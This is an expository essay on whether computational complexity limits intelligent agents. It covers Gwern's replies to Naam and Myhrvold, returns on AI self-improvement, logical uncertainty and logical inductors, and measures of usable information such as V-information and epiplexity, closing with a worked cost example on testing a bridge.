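Gwern fills in the steps that such arguments leave out. Most important tasks would have to be NP-hard or worse and solvable only at small sizes, so that the best agent could handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals. Solving a slightly larger case would have to bring only a slightly larger reward, and that difference would have to stay small in the long run. The conclusion follows if all of this is true, but Gwern thinks every step is doubtful or false.

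### Approximation and typical cases

NP-hardness concerns exact answers to the worst inputs, which agents rarely need. Gwern mentions Jussi Rintanen's planning program, which scheduled satellites by translating the task into a formula with almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses. It found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, without having to undo a choice. Similarly, the best heuristics for the travelling salesman problem get within a small fraction of a per cent of the shortest tour.

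Approximate answers are often good enough for routes, schedules and chip designs. But theorems on Max-Cut and Vertex Cover show that approximation has limits too. These limits again concern the worst case, so they matter most when an opponent can choose the inputs.

Cryptography offers the clearest example of such an opponent, and here the complexity argument works much as its supporters say. An attacker may get some use from half the digits of a private key, but none from an approximate factorisation of the public number. If attackers of a 2,048-bit RSA key obtain a thousand times more computation, the number field sieve formula implies that the key's owner can restore the old safety margin by making the key about 130 digits longer. With standard arithmetic, decryption time is proportional to the cube of the key's length, so decryption becomes only 1.8 times slower. An attacker who is more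 intelligent but uses the same algorithm gains no more than one with faster hardware.

### Constant factors

Two agents can face the same growth rate and still differ greatly in speed. Gwern points out that careful programming and specialised hardware can make a calculation several orders of magnitude faster. He argues that if this lets an agent solve problems two or ten times as large, the difference is not slight.

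How much extra computation helps depends on how quickly the required computation grows with the size of the problem. A machine 1,000 times faster computes the middle column of Rule 30 more than 30 times as far, so the reply holds for that problem. In an exhaustive search over 84 variables, doubling the number of variables takes 2 × 10²⁵ times more computation, and a machine 1,000 times faster can handle only ten more. Naam's side is therefore right that in exponential searches the best agent handles only slightly larger cases, unless it also has a better algorithm.

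A constant-factor speed-up matters most when a problem is only slightly too large to solve. Weis's graphics processors made it feasible to factor a 270-digit number, but the same speed-up would have been useless against a 2,048-bit key.

### Choosing another problem

An agent that can't solve a problem can often get what it wants by solving a different one. Naam cited protein folding as an exponentially hard problem, but AlphaFold 2 predicts the final structure of many proteins without simulating how they fold.

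Gwern's most telling examples concern espionage. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA gets around encryption without a mathematical breakthrough. It intercepts computers in the mail and plants devices in them, steals private keys, taps cables, and puts weaknesses into software that people believe is secure. An agency that can steal a key doesn't have to factor anything, so the difficulty of factoring doesn't protect a message if the locks, staff or software around it fail.

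An agent may be able to control an unstable system without predicting it. Gwern quotes a saying that Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann in a talk about weather: "All processes that are unstable we shall control."

The reply fails when someone needs the exact answer. A mathematician who wants to know whether Othello is a draw can't settle for a program that plays it well. Some substitutes also depend on resources that intelligence doesn't supply. AlphaFold 2, for example, needed a large archive of laboratory measurements.

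### Small advantages and new investment

A better agent's small gains may add up. A company whose capital grows by 6 per cent a year ends up with 1.6 times as much after fifty years as one that grows by 5 per cent. In chess and Hex, a small advantage per move can quickly become a near-certain win over a match. Myhrvold named chess and Go among the impressive achievements of AI. Gwern replies that this undermines his argument, because machines now play both games far better than any person despite the steep complexity that was supposed to stop them. Gwern also cites Aaronson's point that machines would only need to be smarter than us to defeat humanity, and would not have to solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

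Comparisons with people don't settle what happens when machines improve themselves, which Eliezer Yudkowsky treated as a question about *returns on cognitive reinvestment* in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The question is whether an AI that works on improving itself can then do enough extra intellectual work to make the next improvement.

In a simple model, whether improvements speed up or slow down depends on how fast the machine's computing rate grows compared with their difficulty. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much computation as the one before, so difficulty grows exponentially. Each one also lets the machine obtain or use computation at r times the previous rate, through better programs, better chips or more income. If r is 2, improvements arrive at a steady pace. If r is 1.5, each takes a third longer than the last, and after ten of them the wait is about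 18 times as long as at the start. If r is 3, they come faster and faster until something else limits them.

The complexity of the task determines only the doubling. r depends on hardware, markets and the supply of better algorithms, which are mostly outside the scope of complexity theory. Gwern objects mainly that Naam's calculation holds the available computation fixed. He also notes that the 70 per cent can't be meant literally, since a program can produce an equally intelligent one by copying itself.

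Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence. Brains use a great deal of energy, yet natural selection kept enlarging those of our ancestors for millions of years. The benefits of extra intelligence must have continued to outweigh the energy it required, so he concludes that the returns did not fall steeply over that range. Gwern makes a similar argument from neuron counts. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. Each additional neuron may have added less than the last by any behavioural measure, but the total effect on the planet was enormous.

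This is good evidence against the idea that diminishing returns make intelligence unimportant, but poor evidence about r. Our ancestors competed with one another and with other animals, and such contests amplify small leads. Brains also evolved over millions of years and within a narrow range of sizes, so their evolution doesn't show how long a machine could keep improving itself.

The two sides disagree less about particular problems than they seem to. Unless a shortcut exists, complexity limits any agent's ability to break a well-chosen RSA key, solve chess exactly or find a planted clique in a very large network. It has not prevented useful answers about routes, protein structures or next week's weather. The argument that complexity caps an intelligent agent's overall power holds only if most of the agent's goals require solving problems of the first kind, and neither Naam nor Myhrvold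 shows that they do. But Gwern's replies don't show that extra intelligence or computation can always overcome these limits. He concludes only that complexity classes offer little guidance about capabilities, and that anyone who wants to establish limits on them has to analyse particular tasks and resources.

### When to buy more computing power

One good reason for an agent to buy more computation is that it already has almost enough to solve its problem. Factoring a 1,024-bit key takes about 900 GPU-years, so a group with 300 gets nothing useful, but it could factor the key if it tripled its computation. A group that wants to break a 2,048-bit key is too far from having enough, and should save its money or spend a small part of it looking for a better algorithm.

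Using extra computation in that second way may fail, and the chance of success can't be reliably estimated. It makes most sense when a success would apply to many problems, when a program can check a proposed solution, and when few capable searchers have looked before. HAWK met all three conditions. There is nothing left to gain from searching for a better exponent for matrix multiplication, because the lower bound has settled it.

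More hardware is also justified when there are many separate tasks of a manageable size, because the number completed grows in proportion to the hardware. A close contest can justify it too. But if both sides double their computation, each has paid for the machines and neither has improved its chances. Both may still feel obliged to buy them, because a side that doesn't double when its opponent does will lose about two games in three.

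In other cases, something else helps more than extra computation. The laboratory looking for 20 related genes, for example, does better to recruit more patients. For a delivery company, the value of extra computation depends on how good its routes already are. If it spends 100 million dollars a year on driving and its routes are 2 per cent longer than the shortest possible, reducing the excess to 0.1 per cent would save it almost 1.9 million dollars a year. It could therefore reasonably spend a million dollars on computers to do this. Removing the rest of the excess would save at most another 100,000 dollars a year, and proving that the final routes are the shortest would save nothing.

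## Does the distinction between missing information and missing computation survive?

The unlimited reasoner could name the trillionth entry of Rule 30's middle column, settle any 3-SAT formula and factor any RSA key, but she could not read a message encrypted with a one-time pad. Asking what she could work out clearly separates missing information from missing computation in most cases. In mixed cases, such as the weather, it helps to show which part of the question needs data and which needs computation. But real reasoners are short of both, and can find the two shortages hard to tell apart.

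### The case for a sharp line

In some problems, mathematicians can locate the limit set by missing information separately from the limit set by missing computation. A group planted in a network of 10,000 people needs about 27 members before the connections are enough to identify it, and no discovery can lower that figure. How large the group must be for fast methods to find it depends on which methods people have invented so far. By the formulas for very large networks, that size fell from about 61 to about 33 when Kunisky and Mao published their method in 2026.

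Stating the planted clique conjecture requires this distinction, because the conjecture is that no fast method can find a group that the network already determines.

### A coin and a digit of π

Suppose a machine will show either a red or a green light. In one version, the colour depends on a coin toss that has already happened out of sight. In another, it depends on whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar pair of examples to separate *empirical* uncertainty, which is about the world, from *logical* uncertainty, which is about what known facts imply.

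Ruth, who has no computer and a minute to decide, gives each colour a probability of one half in both versions. She accepts the same bets and would pay the same for a tip, so for her decision the digit is equivalent to a coin toss.

The two versions differ once she has more time or an opponent. She could find the digit in an afternoon with a computer, but she could not work out the result of the coin toss however long she thought. She should also be more careful about betting on the digit with strangers, since any of them could have looked it up.

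Standard probability theory does not allow Ruth to be uncertain about the digit. Under its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is even. That follows from arithmetic alone, so any statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Ruth is certain that 1 + 1 = 2, so the theory requires her to be just as certain that the digit is even. This is the problem of logical omniscience again. The theory's laws describe the unlimited reasoner, who is uncertain only about the coin.

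### Is it irrational not to know?

The usual defence of these laws is that a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for anyone who breaks them. Suppose Ruth thinks there is an even chance that 1,591 is prime, and pays 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the number is prime. Since 1,591 is 37 × 43, she loses her 45 cents no matter what happens.

Ian Hacking answered this argument in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967). "However the world turns out" covers only logical possibilities, but Ruth has not yet ruled out that 1,591 is prime. Hacking proposed judging her by her *personal possibilities*, the ones she has not ruled out, and the ticket pays in some of those. When she finds that 37 divides 1,591, she rules out the possibilities in which it pays, just as she would rule out "tails" after seeing a coin land heads. On this view, reasoning and observation change her beliefs in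 the same way.

That seems to excuse laziness, because somebody who never thinks never rules anything out. One reply is that the excuse depends on how much effort the thinking would take and what is at stake. Testing whether 1,591 is prime takes at most twelve divisions, by the primes up to 37. Ruth can reasonably skip them for a 45-cent ticket but not for a 45,000-dollar one. An unlimited reasoner gets the results for free, and I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average, so she has no excuse for not knowing. It is therefore reasonable to demand logical omniscience of her but not of Ruth.

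### A market in mathematical claims

Hacking's proposal allows Ruth to be unsure about a digit of π, but gives no rule for how unsure she should be. No program can work out everything first. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that any computable set of beliefs about logic must leave something out, because there are more consequences than any space can store.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Every day, a slow theorem prover publishes new theorems and a program sets new prices. The program is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited amount.

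If no fast method predicts the digits of π, the program's prices for shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" must settle near 10 cents as n grows. If the program kept pricing them at 6 cents, a trader could buy a thousand for 60 dollars. About a hundred would turn out to be worth a dollar each, for a profit of 40 dollars, and the trader could repeat this forever. To a trader with limited computing power, the late digits of π are as unpredictable as rolls of a ten-sided die.

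This is the best mathematical support for the claim that a limited agent's uncertainty about a determined answer works like ordinary uncertainty. But the theorem prover eventually reaches each digit, and the price of that digit's share then goes to zero or one dollar without any observation, whereas the program can't learn how a hidden coin landed by computation alone.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm wastes resources, has no way of choosing which questions to work on, and comes with guarantees that hold only in the long run. Its price is guaranteed to be near 10 cents for sufficiently late digits, but not for the 87,653rd in particular.

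Some logical uncertainty would also remain however much we computed. Some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms, so the theorem prover never proves or refutes them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the market can still price them, because it considers every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the prover's output so far. These assignments closely resemble Hacking's personal possibilities.

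### Knowing a method

Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, for example by working out 40² − 3². Far fewer can name the prime factors of 1,591, even though the answer has the same content. Aaronson takes this example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who used it to ask whether people who can confirm the product but can't name the factors know what the factors are.

Aaronson suggests that knowing usually means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Ruth has such a method for multiplication but not for factoring. The same idea explains why mathematicians would call 2^43,112,609 − 1 (the largest prime found by 2011) a known prime, but not "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1". Both descriptions pick out exactly one number, but there is a fast method for writing out the digits of the first, and nobody knows a comparably fast method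 that is guaranteed to find the second.

Even if Ruth also knew every method she could build from the ones she has, she might not be omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed a few basic operations, including addition and multiplication but not raising one number to the power of another, and rules for combining them. He showed that the functions anyone can build this way are exactly those a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. So if factoring has no polynomial-time method, Ruth could know everything that follows from Cobham's rules and still be unable to factor large numbers.

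Aaronson himself raises several objections. One is that someone who already has every polynomial-time method would seem unable to learn a new one. He replies that she may have an ability without knowing it. Another is that it is unclear which family a question belongs to. Testing whether a large number is composite is hard for a person, but anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in 0 can tell at once that it is composite.

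The last objection Aaronson considers is about ordinary chess. The board has a fixed size, so perfect play takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰, which formally counts as polynomial time. He replies that growth rates are usually a good guide to practical difficulty, so they should count as explanations until someone shows otherwise. That reply has looked somewhat weaker since October 2026, when the new 3-SAT algorithms improved the growth rate without helping on any formula that fits into a computer. He concludes that complexity theory is not close to solving the problem of logical omniscience and has clarified only the limiting case in which the questions grow without bound.

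### When data replace computation

If data and computation can replace each other, it may seem pointless to ask which one is missing. A laboratory looking for twenty related genes, for example, can recruit more patients instead of searching through all possible sets of twenty. Similarly, AlphaFold 2 uses evolutionarily related protein sequences and experimentally determined structures instead of simulating how a protein folds.

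Enough data can replace any computation, since the data could include the answer, but more computation can reduce the amount of data needed only down to a limit. In the gene example, the best possible test needs about 180 patients, so a faster computer would not help a laboratory that has only 50.

A laboratory with 500 patients has enough data to determine whether the twenty genes act together, so by the unlimited reasoner's test it lacks only computation. But the search is infeasible, and the sensible remedy is to recruit about 3,200 more patients. The test therefore correctly identifies what would be enough to get the answer, but not the most practical way to get it.

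### When an experiment does the computing

Anfinsen found the folded form of ribonuclease A by letting the chain fold in water, a process no computer of his time could have simulated. *The Structure of Opacity* similarly argues that when nobody can deduce what a drug will do to a whole body, a trial may be the most efficient way to find out.

One objection to treating an experiment as a computation is that every physical process computes something, so the description adds nothing. Some philosophers have argued that even a waterfall can play chess. Its different starting states lead to different final states, so one could label the starting states as chess positions and the final states as good moves. Aaronson replies that anyone using the waterfall this way would already have to know the good move to label the final state correctly, so whoever chose the labels would do all the computation.

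Protein folding passes this test because the experiment replaces a computation. Making a chain of amino acids from its sequence is routine, and the hard step, folding, happens through the physical interaction of the chain and the surrounding water. Measuring the finished structure doesn't require working out how the chain folded.

If the unlimited reasoner knew a protein's sequence, the solution around it and the exact laws of physics, she would learn nothing from watching it fold. She would still learn from a drug trial, because nobody has recorded the full state of each patient's body. A trial therefore supplies both missing data and missing computation, and its price doesn't show how much it supplies of each.

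A simulation that uses the wrong formulas for the forces can fail to fold a protein, as apparently happened with FiP35, but a real protein is always subject to the real forces. An experiment can therefore correct mistaken assumptions. When it does, it supplies information even though the laws of nature completely fix the outcome.

### Hints and stored answers

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) considers the value of learning the first 20 digits of a lock's combination. Standard decision theory assumes that computation uses no resources, so an agent who could work out the whole combination would pay nothing for part of it. The hint becomes valuable once the theory accounts for the resources that computation uses. If the combination has 25 digits and a program has to try every possibility, the hint reduces the number of attempts from 10²⁵ to 100,000.

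The same goes for RSA. Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 that half the digits of one prime factor are enough to factor the public modulus quickly. For a 2,048-bit key, those digits, about 155 of them, would save an attacker a trillion GPU-years. Yet they contain no information in Shannon's sense for anyone who has the public key, because the key already determines them.

Such a hint is sometimes stored computation. A table of logarithms, for example, records work that somebody did so that others needn't repeat it. But Alice chose her primes first and then multiplied them, which took a fraction of a second, so she never did the trillion GPU-years of work needed to factor the product. In every practical sense, she has a piece of information that an eavesdropper lacks.

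This seems to me the most convincing argument for weakening the distinction, because it shows that Shannon's measure leaves out something people buy, steal and protect. The unlimited reasoner's test still classifies the primes correctly, but a theory of information for limited agents has to count them as information.

### Why computation seems unable to create information

In Shannon's theory, the information that one thing carries about another is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty, measured in bits. Under the *data processing inequality*, no calculation on the data can increase this amount. The argument assumes that the recipient could do any calculation herself, so the original data must be at least as informative as the result.

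*Kolmogorov complexity*, another classical measure, leads to nearly the same conclusion. It is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, however long the program runs. A billion entries of Rule 30's middle column have very low complexity because a few lines of code produce them. DeepMind's program AlphaZero used only the rules of chess and games against itself to learn to play better than any person. The rules and the learning method are short, so by this measure the megabytes of numbers it learned contain almost no information.

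### Information that an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop the assumption of unlimited computing power. They describe an observer by a set V of prediction methods available to her. A method takes some data X and gives probabilities for an unknown Y. If it gave the true outcome a probability of p, its penalty is log₂(1/p) bits, so certainty in the right answer costs nothing and a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit. The *V-entropy* of Y given X, written H_V(Y | X), is the smallest average penalty that any method in V achieves. The *V-information* from X to Y is the reduction in penalty that the data allow:

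I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose X is a random two-digit number from 00 to 99, and Y is whether its digits add up to an even number. The observer can read only one digit. Either digit alone leaves the chances at fifty-fifty, so the V-information is zero. If someone then writes the last digit of the sum next to the number, the observer can read that digit instead, and the V-information rises to one bit. Shannon's measure is one bit both before and after, because an observer without limits could always add the digits.

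Decryption can also make information usable. Xu and colleagues note that an encrypted message and its plain text carry equal Shannon information about, say, an opponent's plans, but a person or an ordinary language program can use only the plain text. V-information, their measure of usable information, also depends on direction. Two primes carry much more usable information about their product than the product carries about them, although Shannon's measure is the same in both directions.

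When V contains every possible method, V-information equals Shannon information, so the theory includes the unlimited reasoner as its extreme case. For more limited reasoners, the amount of information in a file depends on the methods they can use. Xu and colleagues regard having to state which methods are available as an advantage.

### Epiplexity

V-information needs a particular question Y. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much a limited observer can learn from data before anyone has chosen a question. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. For each program, they add its length in bits to the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. P* is the program with the smallest total. Its length is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the remaining bits are the *time-bounded entropy*.

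For a million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the best program specifies little more than those odds, and recording the tosses themselves takes about 469,000 more bits. The data contain much randomness but almost no structure. For any observer with limited time, the same is true of a million pseudorandom bits, so the computation that expanded them from a short seed has created randomness for that observer.

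Computation can create structure as well. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what a row of 64 random cells would look like after 48 steps of a cellular automaton. Under Rule 15, each new cell is the opposite of the one to its upper left, so 48 steps move the row 48 places to the right. The models learned this almost immediately, and entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under Rule 30 they made no progress, which gave high entropy and no epiplexity. Under Rule 54, whose behaviour is complicated but partly predictable, they kept improving as training continued, and epiplexity was high.

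A program that contains Rule 30 can compute all 48 steps with 3,072 cell updates, in far less than a second. By the definition, that short, fast program would leave no uncertainty. The experiment therefore measured what language models learned from examples, not what a time limit makes impossible. Finzi and colleagues say they search only among neural networks because searching all programs is infeasible. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) similarly notes that the epiplexity of simulated market prices can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code.

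Both theories limit how long a prediction method may run, but not how long it takes to find the method. Suppose an archive contains a million messages encrypted with one RSA key. A short, fast program with the private key written into it can read them all. If V contains every short, fast program, the archive contains a lot of usable information, even though nobody without the key can find the right program. Epiplexity counts the key as about a thousand bits of structure to be learned, which fits the conclusion that Alice's primes are information for a limited observer, but it leaves out the computation needed to find them. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) similarly describes epiplexity as an in-principle quantity that doesn't account for how learning happens.

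The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board, or as the board followed by the moves. In Shannon's theory, both orders contain the same amount of information. With enough training, the models predicted the second order less accurately but learned more structure from it, presumably because they had to infer which moves could have led to that board.

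These measurements go well beyond what anyone has proved. If one-way functions exist, some data have an epiplexity that grows at least like the logarithm of their length, which for a million bits means at least some constant times 20. The two methods of estimating epiplexity often give values that differ severalfold, although they tend to rank datasets in the same order.

### Measuring both shortages at once

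These theories make the old distinction more precise. Having more prediction methods to choose from never makes the best available prediction worse, so a limited observer's uncertainty is always at least as great as an unlimited reasoner's. The unlimited reasoner's uncertainty comes from missing information, and any additional uncertainty the limited observer has comes from missing computation.

Suppose a machine has two lights, one controlled by the hidden coin and the other by the digit of π. Ruth is missing two bits, while the reasoner, who can compute the digit, is missing only the bit for the coin. With a computer, Ruth could work out the digit too, but she would still be missing the coin's bit until somebody looked. The distinction between missing information and missing computation remains clear, although many real questions involve both.

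### Buying a measurement or a calculation

A haulage firm wants to take a heavy transformer across an old bridge. Temporary supports cost $20,000 and always work. Crossing without them is free if the bridge is strong enough and costs $200,000 in repairs if it isn't.

The firm has the drawings and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance the design is strong enough. A simulation based on them would settle this for 1,000 dollars. Even if the design is good, there is a 5 per cent chance that rust has weakened the bridge too much, which the drawings can't show. A load test, in which engineers put gradually heavier weights on the bridge and measure how far it bends, would settle everything for 6,000 dollars.

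With no further checks, the chance that the bridge is too weak is 24 per cent. Crossing would then cost 48,000 dollars on average, so the firm would pay for supports. Its options are:

| Plan | Average cost in dollars |
|---|---|
| Supports, no checks | 20,000 |
| Simulation only | 13,000 |
| Load test only | 10,800 |
| Simulation, then a load test if the design is good | 10,600 |

The firm's best plan is to buy the simulation first and pay for the load test only if the design passes. It judges both by their price and their chance of changing its decision, so it would make the same choice without distinguishing missing information from missing computation.

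But the firm first has to get those figures, and *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) points out that working out such probabilities can itself take a lot of computation. The distinction helps here. Even a free simulation would save the firm only $8,000 on average compared with paying for supports without any checks, and a better computer couldn't increase that saving, because the drawings don't show the rust. A free load test would save $15,200. The firm can also reuse the simulation for every other bridge built from the same drawings, but it has to check each bridge separately for rust.

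The distinction also lets us calculate the cost of each shortage separately. Someone who already knew the state of the bridge would pay only for the supports it needed, 4,800 dollars on average. The unlimited reasoner could skip the simulation but would still need the load test whenever the design was good, so she would pay 9,600 dollars on average. The firm pays 10,600, of which 4,800 is due to missing information and 1,000 to missing computation.
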